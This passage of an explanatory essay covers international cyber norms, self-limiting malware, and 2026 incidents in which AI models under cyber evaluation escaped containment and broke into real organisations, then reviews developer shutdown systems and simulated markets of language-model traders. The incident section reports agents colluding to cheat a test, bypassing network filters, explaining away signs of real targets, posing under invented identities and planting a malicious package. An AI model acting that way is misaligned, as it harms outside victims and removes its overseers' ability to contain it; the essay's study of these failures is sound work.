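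Verification looks like the harder problem. The proposal cites the success of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, but that body's inspectors can watch a state destroy its stocks, whereas a state could switch off a software limit the day after an inspection. An army that halts alone may lose territory, not just some business as a trading firm would, so each side would have a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

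### What states have agreed

States have agreed on much weaker commitments. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. The norms are voluntary and cover subjects from human rights to the reporting of software flaws. Three of them bear directly on an incident that is spreading:

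- *Requests for help.* A state should respond to appropriate requests from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. If the attack comes from its own territory, it should respond to requests to reduce it.
- *Misuse of territory.* A state should not knowingly allow others to use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.
- *Response teams.* A state should not harm another state's authorised emergency response teams, the specialists who contain and repair computer incidents. It should not use its own teams for attacks either.

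Response teams contain the damage in a cyber incident. If an attack disabled them, each further intrusion would last longer and spread further, much as a falling market falls further when buyers withdraw.

The other two norms depend on someone asking a state to act. A state breaks no norm by failing to stop an attack from its territory that it does not know about. A second group of UN experts confirmed in 2021 that states need not monitor everything on their networks. The group advised the affected state to notify the state from which the attack seems to come, and the notified state to acknowledge the message, which does not mean accepting blame.

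In May 2024 the UN opened a directory so that governments know whom to contact when they need to notify each other. Each participating state lists a diplomatic and a technical contact. More than a hundred states have joined, and the UN's disarmament office sends test messages to check that the contacts answer. In July 2025 UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary groups. The forum decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Neither the forum nor the directory gives anyone the power to stop an operation.

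Evidence on whether states follow the norms is limited. No institution rules on violations, and the main survey of how states carry out the norms relies on the states' own descriptions. Restraint is also hard to observe, because a decision not to attack leaves no public trace.

Some violations are easier to see. In December 2015, within months of the experts' agreement, an attack on Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to about 225,000 customers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off internet users across Europe and interrupted the remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denies such attacks.

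Rivals have sometimes granted each other's requests for help. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a criminal group that locked victims' files for ransom, and said it had acted on an American request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and the cooperation collapsed. A channel that works only while relations are tolerable is least reliable during a crisis between the two governments, when a flash war would be most likely.

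### Limits that attackers build in

The makers of a cyber operation can limit it themselves before they release it. Three well-known programs that spread from computer to computer had very different limits:

| Program | Limit | Spread | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | An expiry date in June 2012, and damage only to equipment matching its target | About 100,000 computers by September 2010, most of them in Iran | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant |
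| WannaCry, May 2017 | An off switch that an outsider found by accident | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Locked files and an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments in England's health service |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | None that kept it inside Ukraine | Companies around the world | About $10 billion |

The security company Symantec counted the Stuxnet infections, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated the damage to the centrifuges. The figures for WannaCry come from Europol and Britain's National Audit Office, and the White House estimated the cost of NotPetya.

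Journalists have widely reported that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, though neither government has acknowledged it. The program's most important limit was probably that it damaged only equipment that matched its target, so it did little harm elsewhere. Its limits on spread were less effective. Its most famous limit was an expiry date, but researchers discovered it two years before that date, when it had already spread far beyond its target. Its makers also let each infected memory stick pass it to at most three computers, but that cap does not keep R, the average number of new infections caused by each infection, below 1. A limit on the harm from each infection can therefore work even when the limits on spread fail, although the owners of about 100,000 infected computers still had to clean them.

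NotPetya had neither kind of protection. It entered through accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used, and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The American and British governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, which Russia denies.

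NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft. If the attribution to Russia is right, even the risk of damage at home did not make the attackers build in a working limit, and most of the damage fell on people they had no reason to protect.

The WannaCry ransomware, which the American and British governments attribute to North Korea, stopped spreading largely by luck. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, wanted to track the infections, so he registered an unused web address that the program tried to contact. Infected computers that could reach the address stopped passing the program on. Files that were already locked stayed locked, but Hutchins had become something like a referee over every copy that could reach his address. Other people then tried to knock the address offline, which would have let the program spread again, and within days there were new versions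 that didn't check the address at all. A single off switch is worth attacking because so much depends on it, and it controls only the copies that include it.

### A standard for responsible attacks

In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, a 2021 essay for the website Lawfare, Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work proposed that governments agree on how to attack responsibly. They argued that because states will keep spying and sabotaging, states should at least test their tools, restrict automated spread, and avoid leaving behind access that criminals could use.

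In one recent spying campaign, which the American government attributes to Russia, about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update that gave the spies a way in, but the spies exploited only about a hundred companies and nine American federal agencies. In another, which the United States and its allies attribute to China, hackers broke into tens of thousands of email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left many of them open to other attackers. The second campaign was riskier for bystanders, even if the first gathered more valuable secrets.

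One objection to such a standard is that it could excuse the first campaign, because a government might call a large break-in responsible and expect a milder response. A standard based on careful testing and precise targeting also favours states with the money and skill for both. Victims who discover an intruder can't tell whether the operation has a built-in expiry date, so they may have to assume the worst and respond accordingly.

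These objections apply more to the standard's diplomatic value than to the limits themselves. An expiry date or a restriction on spread protects bystanders even if nobody gives the attacker credit. Some governments have adopted similar language. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive operations, promised that they would be accountable, precise and calibrated, though outsiders still have no way to check the precision of a secret operation.

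### AI models that reached real systems in 2026

Developers test how well their models can attack computers, usually by hiding a piece of information in an artificial network and telling the model to break in and find it. In 2026, models in several of these tests attacked real organisations instead, causing intrusions that no attacker had planned.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of such a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack. According to Techdirt's summary of the findings, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. One message board collected more than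 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined about 141,000 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. In the most serious case, a model extracted several hundred rows of a real company's data from a database.

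Other developers had similar trouble. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Only the Hugging Face attack fits the definition of a cascade, because the agents passed messages to one another and their combined effort far exceeded what a single agent had started. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one agent working alone, but they weaken the argument that cyber attacks need long preparation. Anthropic found that each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no person directing the model. The targets in its first three incidents had basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so these cases are weaker evidence about well-defended networks. The Hugging Face attack is more worrying for such networks, since OpenAI's models escaped their test through a previously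 unknown flaw.

Some of the models had the chance to stop themselves, and one internal research model did so when it realised that its target was real. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode from various points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even the lower rate is far too high for a limit meant to protect outsiders.

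A model also needs a way to stop. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### Who noticed, and how late

The delays between the incidents and the first notice to outsiders were often long:

| Incident | When it happened | Notice or disclosure | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January | After its discovery in August | At least 7 months |
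| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 27 July | 3 months |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki as a message board | By May | Early September | Over 3 months |
| An OpenAI agent bypasses restrictions on an Australian health statistics site | June | September | 3 months |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | 21 July | 1 to 2 weeks |

Victims could not be relied on to detect the intrusions. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic itself noticed only when it reviewed its records, and its first search missed the January incident, which it found while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

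Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The model invented several identities and tried to persuade the maintainers of a public software project to accept harmful code. The institute noticed the incident when the model's attempt to get around a network restriction set off a security alert. The alert therefore detected a side effect rather than the harmful act itself.

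Techdirt reports that OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki long before the public did. The Australian case caused a diplomatic complaint. 罗 (2026) writes in the Beijing News report *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that Australia's prime minister called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable. By mid-September, OpenAI had found about 24 incidents of misbehaviour by its agents and notified dozens of outside parties. It expected the full review to take months more.

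### What the developers stopped

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs that a model might have reached the internet. In August OpenAI went further with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.

OpenAI also set a rule for future alarms. Its monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, Fortune (2026) reported. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the run at once. This rule is sensible because it requires staff to halt the run if they are still uncertain. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff tried to diagnose a faulty trading program while it was still running.

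The new procedure failed its first well-documented trial. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filters that were supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Luo Yidan of the Beijing News adds that staff were confused about whether to pause, and that a separate monitor for this kind of traffic did not cover that training environment.

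OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It announced this pause on 26 September, six days after the escape, according to Luo. The company would restart only after checking its repairs and finishing more tests in which people or models tried to break them. It did not continue with the model that had escaped, and planned to train a replacement from scratch. It also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar."

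OpenAI has since described a faster stop in *Control Room*. A central system connects every job in which a research model produces output, and can end that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail. If it goes down itself, the models' output stops too, which halts work unnecessarily but prevents the models from running uncontrolled.

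The 35 seconds start with the decision to stop, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide. In the September incident, an immediate decision after the acknowledgement would have stopped the model about 19 minutes after its misbehaviour began, instead of more than two and a half hours. Detection would have taken nearly all of those 19 minutes. OpenAI can remove the human delay in the clearest cases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

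Control Room can stop every research job at OpenAI, which makes it a central referee inside the company. For the rest of the world it is a self-imposed limit, since it cannot stop a competitor's model or remove anything OpenAI's own model has already left on someone else's computer.

Developers also have some reason to let others pause first. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult. A joint pause would remove the advantage of continuing while others stop, but competitors who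 agree to slow down together can face challenges under competition law. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's public call for a slower pace, which Altman supported, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

OpenAI's safety policy commits it to "halt further development" if a model reaches a certain level of risk before the right safeguards exist. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts thought a model might already have passed that level. OpenAI adopted the policy voluntarily. European law requires developers to have a policy of this kind, but a developer that measures its own models still has a good deal of control over when the limit triggers.

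### Telling others in time

To contain an incident, a developer has to stop its own agents and also warn others soon enough for them to protect their systems or stop their own agents.

During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. PyPI's automatic security checks then removed the package. Stopping the model would have prevented its further actions but left the package available for others to install. PyPI could remove it for everyone because it controls its own library, much as an exchange controls its own market. Anthropic found out weeks or months later and could only tell PyPI what had happened.

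An example with invented numbers shows how much an early warning can matter. Suppose an agent compromises 20 organisations, and each compromised organisation passes the problem on to an average of 1.5 others the next day. The developer then stops the agent, so it compromises no more organisations itself, but the problem keeps spreading from the first 20. After five days the total is about 416. Now suppose a warning after the first day lets organisations block two thirds of further infections, which lowers the average from 1.5 to 0.5. The spread then dies out at a total of about 80. If the same warning comes two days later, the final total is about 230.

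The events of July are good evidence that disclosure can also lead other developers to stop their own agents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began its review, which no authority had ordered, and halted its cyber tests. By the next day it had found three incidents that it had missed for up to three months. If OpenAI had reported its agents' earlier misbehaviour when it first learned of it, Anthropic might have started its review sooner.

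Incident reports written quickly are less accurate. In July Anthropic described its incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models had believed that real systems were part of an exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly, and it regretted making such strong claims so early. But the victims could change their passwords without an explanation of the models' reasoning. An early warning can give the time of the incident, the affected systems and the steps to take, and leave the causes for a later report.

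### The Paris Call

The newest international commitment, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, covers both halting and notifying others. A group of governments and AI companies signed it on 9 November 2026, and the French presidency published it (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

Developers who signed the pledge promised to build ways of stopping the models they run, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. This is a self-imposed limit, since it covers only operations "within their control". It would cover OpenAI's research models, for example, but not copies of a model whose files other people have downloaded.

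The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full on Government.nl, commits its signatories to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. It calls rapid alerts essential to prevent "cascading systemic risks" and covers alerts between companies, between governments, and between the two. This is wider than the UN directory, which lists only government contacts and gives an AI company no obvious person to call when its agent enters a foreign system. The signatories also want to agree on how to classify incidents, since companies might otherwise rate the same incident differently, one as serious and another as a routine fault.

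The commitment is much vaguer about how any of this will happen. The signatories recognise the value of sharing "timely" information but set no deadline, so it is unclear from the text whether Australia's three-month wait would count as a breach. They agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism would help and what it might cover. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that there are also no shared risk limits that would oblige several developers to stop at the same point.

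Another weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement. The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, and Google and Meta are two of the four developers whose models entered real systems during tests. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies.

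A company outside the Paris Call can still act on a public warning, as Anthropic did in July without any agreement. But it has not promised to issue one, and an organisation its agents break into may have to discover the intrusion itself.

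## Simulated markets with language-model traders

It is hard to tell how much a particular stop achieved in a real cascade, because researchers can't rerun the cascade with a different limit in place, as they can in a simulated market. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with both limits on trading agents and a pause imposed by the exchange, then ran identical shocks with each limit switched on or off. They say they were the first to do this with decisions taken from language models.

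### How three models trade

Before building the market, Wang and Saxena measured how language models make trading decisions. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash (here Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini) to manage an account holding 300 shares of one company. Each model saw 108 market snapshots, three times each, and replied with an order to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots covered three companies and price changes from −6% to +6% over the last five minutes. The shares were either newly bought or down 3% from their purchase price. Half the snapshots included a headline with an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

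DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares.

Without a headline, the models behaved quite differently. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold after large falls if the account was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases when the fall was 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, so it could sometimes absorb other traders' selling, but it sometimes sold if the account was down.

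The models also sold in response to hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three always sold after reading a fake press release that in 2000 cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after reading a false tweet sent in 2013 from the Associated Press's hacked account. Luna nearly always held after reading the tweet, usually replying that the news needed confirmation.

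Gemini's result depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. The original did, and Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognized the old hoax rather than assessed the report, which would not help against a new hoax.

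### The simulated market

The market runs for one hour and trades one stock worth exactly $100 a share. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, and this impact grows up to fivefold as the price becomes more volatile. The absorbers are *value traders*, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

Up to 800 agents, each with 300 shares, trade alongside them. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds because TradingAgents, a popular published system, took at least that long to reach a decision. The agents start their cycles at different times. At each decision, an agent buys or sells with the probability that Wang and Saxena had measured for its model in similar conditions.

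One of three shocks arrives after ten minutes:

- a fake headline, which reaches about 14 agents in 15 and by itself lowers the price by only 0.1%;
- a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes;
- an outside crash, in which a program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, as a rough copy of 2010.

The value traders' rule largely determines how far the two selling programs move the price. The smaller program sells 200 shares a second. Value traders buy that many once the price is $2.50 below value, so the fall should stop near there, and in the simulation it averages 2.6%. The larger program sells about 733 shares a second, which value traders match once the price is $9.17 below value, and the simulated fall is 9.2%.

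The same calculation underestimates the fall after the headline. With 400 agents, about 373 receive the headline, and together they hold about 112,000 shares. If they all sell within 240 seconds, they sell about 467 shares a second, which the value traders would match at a gap of under $6. But the deepest fall averaged about 9.6%, probably because each agent sells 300 shares in a single order. Each order pushes the price down before the value traders can respond, and the effect grows as liquidity thins.

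A test with smaller orders supports this. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of 5% or more. With 200 agents, around 90% of runs had a flash crash when each agent sold in a single order, and none did when each agent split its sale into four orders spread over its cycle. With 400 agents, every run crashed even when the orders were split.

The headline crash comes mostly from many agents reacting to one event. The outside crash shows a cascade more clearly, because agents sell in response to the price and their sales push it further down. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average fall grew from 9.2% to 17.3%. Under the amplification formula 1/(1 − R), that corresponds to a reaction number R of about 0.47. Gemini agents deepened the fall to 10.8%, and Luna agents, which ignore prices, did not change it.

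### Limits on the agents and a pause on the market

Wang and Saxena tested three limits on the agents themselves. An *order freeze* blocks every agent's new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. Judging from the model's settings, that is roughly 0.2% of the price. *Hard loss limits* stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% and cap its holding at 300 shares. Ordinary software enforces both of these without waiting for the language model. A *second-source rule* lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

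They also simulated Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that American exchanges apply to single shares. The table gives the average deepest fall, in per cent, with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Limit in force | Fake headline | Selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second-source rule | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
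| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| (No agents in the market) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The order freeze works against all three shocks because the first few sales trigger it and it then blocks the rest. It can't hold the outside crash below 9.2%, because someone else owns the program behind that crash, and a self-imposed limit can at best remove what its owner's agents add to a crash.

The loss limits work well when agents react to prices, since an agent that has lost 3% must stop before it can add much to the selling. They work less well against the headline, because agents that decide early sell before they have lost anything. The remaining agents stop once the price has fallen about 3%, which is consistent with the average fall of 3.6%. Even so, 6% of these runs ended in a flash crash.

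Limit Up-Limit Down never paused trading after the headline. If the price stays at $100 for one minute and then falls steadily to $92 over the next four, its five-minute average is $96.80. The lower edge of the 5% band is then $91.96, just below the price. A pause also requires the price to stay at the edge for 15 seconds, so a brief dip would not trigger one. The band may still have blocked some of the deepest dips, which would explain why the average fall was 8.2% rather than 9.6%.

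The exchange's pause did better in the outside crash, where it stopped trading about twice per run and the agents added 3.7 percentage points to the fall instead of 8.1. During each pause their orders waited in a queue, so the pause only postponed the sales. On a real exchange, traders could have cancelled some of those orders, and an auction might have attracted buyers.

Much of the difference in this comparison comes from the trigger, because the freeze reacts to a fall of about 0.2% and the exchange's pause to a fall of about 5%. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about who should impose a stop than it first appears. An exchange could use a more sensitive trigger, but it would then interrupt everyone's trading far more often.

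### Stopping compared with selling

In 450 runs, covering all three models and all three shocks, agents sold at the 3% loss threshold instead of halting. The price fell by more than half in 400 of these runs.

The collapse was so deep partly because the agents were so alike. They had the same threshold and similar holdings, so a fall of about 3% could make nearly all of them sell. If 400 agents sold 120,000 shares at once, the price would drop by $48 even at the calm-market impact of $0.0004 a share. Real investors buy at different prices and choose different thresholds, so their stop-losses would go off more gradually. But unlike halting, selling would still push the price towards other investors' thresholds.

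In the outside crash, the price still collapsed in all 150 runs after the order freeze was added, because the stop-losses responded directly to the broker's prices and bypassed the freeze. An owner who installs a freeze on an agent but leaves a stop-loss on the account is therefore still exposed to this cascade.

Wang and Saxena tested the usual objection to halting, that it traps investors in a falling share, by making the share's true value drop by 8%. Without limits, 400 agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who held their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

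This answers the objection only for news that the market absorbs quickly. The model's value traders always know what the share is worth. If bad news about a real company emerges over several days, an investor who sells on the first day may avoid much of the loss. An agent that halts after losing 3% would give up that chance.

### False halts, faster agents and different clocks

The freeze is sensitive enough to trigger even when nothing is wrong. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, for about six minutes of lost trading. Gemini agents trade more in calm markets, and the freeze halted 400 of them 2.4 times an hour, for about 24 minutes. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal variation reduced the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the higher threshold and the loss limits together, the average fall in each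 shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

With the original freeze and loss limits together, Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour fell from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. Much of that drop seems to come from the 300-share cap, which kept the agents from buying because they already held 300 shares. When Wang and Saxena raised the cap to 600, trading returned to 9.8% and the loss limits protected the market almost as well.

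When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they deepened the outside crash to 35.9%. R, estimated with the same rough formula as before, rose from 0.47 to 0.74. The selling program lasted five minutes, so each fast agent could decide five times while it ran, and each slow agent only once or twice. The freeze and loss limits together still kept the fall at 9.2%.

Owners might also reduce the danger by having their agents act at different intervals. In the main experiment, every agent acted once in each four-minute period. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle, from one minute to ten, the orders spread out. With 400 agents, a headline then caused a flash crash in 13% of runs instead of all of them. With 600 agents, it still did so in 97%, so varied timing only raises the number of agents needed for a crash.

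### If only some agents have the limit

Wang and Saxena tested a second-source rule that failed for a random part of the population. The headline caused a flash crash in 88% of runs when the rule failed for half of 400 agents, and in 80% to 100% of runs when it failed for a quarter of 800. They did not test giving the freeze or the loss limits to only some of the agents.

Both cases left 200 agents free to sell. In a market with no limits, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 92% of runs, compared with 30% for 150 agents and 2% for 100. The number of unrestrained agents therefore appears to matter much more than the share of agents with the rule.

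As a rough estimate from these figures, leaving only 100 agents unrestrained would prevent most headline crashes. That would require an effective limit on about three quarters of the agents in a population of 400, or seven eighths in a population of 800. A freeze might need slightly wider adoption than a second-source rule, because it lets the first sales through.

Partial adoption should have a more gradual effect when a crash has an outside cause. In the outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents brought the average fall to 17.3%. Halving their number reduced it to 13.8%, and doubling their number raised it to 23.7%. Fully restraining half of 400 agents would therefore remove a little less than half of the extra fall caused by all 400.

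Owners have some reason to adopt limits for their own sake. After the fake headline, investors with agents lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings when there were 400 agents and 10.5% when there were 800. The price later recovered, so an investor whose agent had stayed out would have lost nothing. The incentive is weaker if the price might not recover, because the earliest sellers then do best.

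Even so, when Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading agents, they found none with a halt that works without waiting for the language model. None of the seven agents with released code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These seven also need extra software to send orders to a broker, so whoever connects one has to add both that software and the limits. Banks may be no better prepared. In a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, cited by Wang and Saxena, 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

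### If the buyers leave

The value traders in this market never run out of money, breach a risk limit or doubt their data. In 2010, real traders who had been absorbing the selling withdrew, partly because of limits much like the ones tested here.

In one variation, Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' demand from the start. The outside crash alone then lowered the price by 18.4%, twice as much as before, and 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 31.6%. The freeze and loss limits still prevented nearly all of the agents' additional damage, but the price fell by about 18% anyway. The simulation therefore supports freezing agents that sell, but not freezing everyone. If the value traders had been automated agents with the same freeze, the first sharp fall would have frozen the buyers too.

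Language models may not make dependable value traders. *Machine Spirits* (Maxime Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models in a laboratory market that economists had previously run with people. Six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 rounds and earn more for accurate forecasts. The price in each round is the average forecast for the next round plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05 to allow for 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so high forecasts nearly come true.

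When all six agents used the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Three models kept the price at or near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models had formed bubbles on their own. Some bubbles appeared after 25 calm rounds.

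The most worrying result is that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, which had been steady when trading with copies of themselves, began following trends when Saxena and colleagues placed each with five trend-following agents. Each model first forecast 60, then switched after finding that this earned too little. Gemini earned about 536 points a round, against 388 for the trend followers, and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini earned only 320 and made the bubbles slower to form.

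A model that anchors the price in one market can therefore amplify swings in another, and may profit from doing so. The agents in this market only made forecasts, and nobody was committed to buying below the true value, so trends were easier to sustain than in Wang and Saxena's market. Still, the result shows that testing a model among copies of itself is a poor way to predict whether it will absorb swings.

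### One share in a thin market

A simulation with only one stock cannot show selling spread from one stock to another. In Paulin and colleagues' model of indebted funds, funds that lost money on one stock had to sell another. An agent barred from trading the first stock might also sell another, unless its limit covered the whole account.

The numbers of agents in the experiment also apply to a thinly traded share. Wang and Saxena repeated the main test in markets two, five and ten times as deep, and the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion. With five times the depth, 1,500 agents were enough. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and make similar decisions, which is much less likely for accounts picked at random.

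Some results rest on little data, since each model gave only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and account state. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases. But with 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which the smaller selling program became a flash crash ranged from none to all. The headline result is firmer, because it held when Wang and Saxena had Luna make each agent's decision live during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

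### How alike the models are

A headline causes a crash only if many agents respond to it in the same way. In Wang and Saxena's market, using several models did not prevent this: with 200 agents split evenly among the three models, 92% of headline runs still crashed. Giving agents different investing styles helped more, because those told to buy and hold or to look for value usually did not sell. With five styles, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs, but 400 agents caused one every time.

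Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similar the models' decisions are. They split each order into two parts. The first responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and pushes the price toward that value. The second reflects everything else, such as recent trends or a model's habits.

If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large group. If they are correlated, some of the error stays. With a variance of σ² for one agent's remainder and an average correlation of ρ between two agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

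ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Only the second term shrinks as agents join. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, so ρ is about 0.5. The variance is about 0.011 with ten agents and still 0.010 with a million. If the agents were independent, ten would be enough to reduce it to 0.002.

These estimates come from seven models' responses to 64 market scenarios. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. If that holds generally, buying models from several companies gives less protection than it seems to. However, the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they are not independent, and the statistical test probably overstates the certainty. The models ranged from a very small one to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all were well behind the best models of late 2026.

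Acting alike can help or harm a market. Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. The researchers then added commentary to every model's input in every round, saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders.

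That result is somewhat less surprising because the commentary also told the models to trade on the lower estimate. The market had no value traders to correct the error, and Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. Still, the result supports Wang and Saxena's finding that shared false information is especially dangerous.

A US central bank study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), seems to point the other way. It used language models to repeat an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. At the starting price of 50, a signal that the asset is worth 100 raises its expected value to 70, so the trader should buy. A trader who ignores the signal and copies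 earlier traders is herding.

The four language models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They made the same trade regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When they did so, they usually traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice might therefore lead to fewer bubbles.

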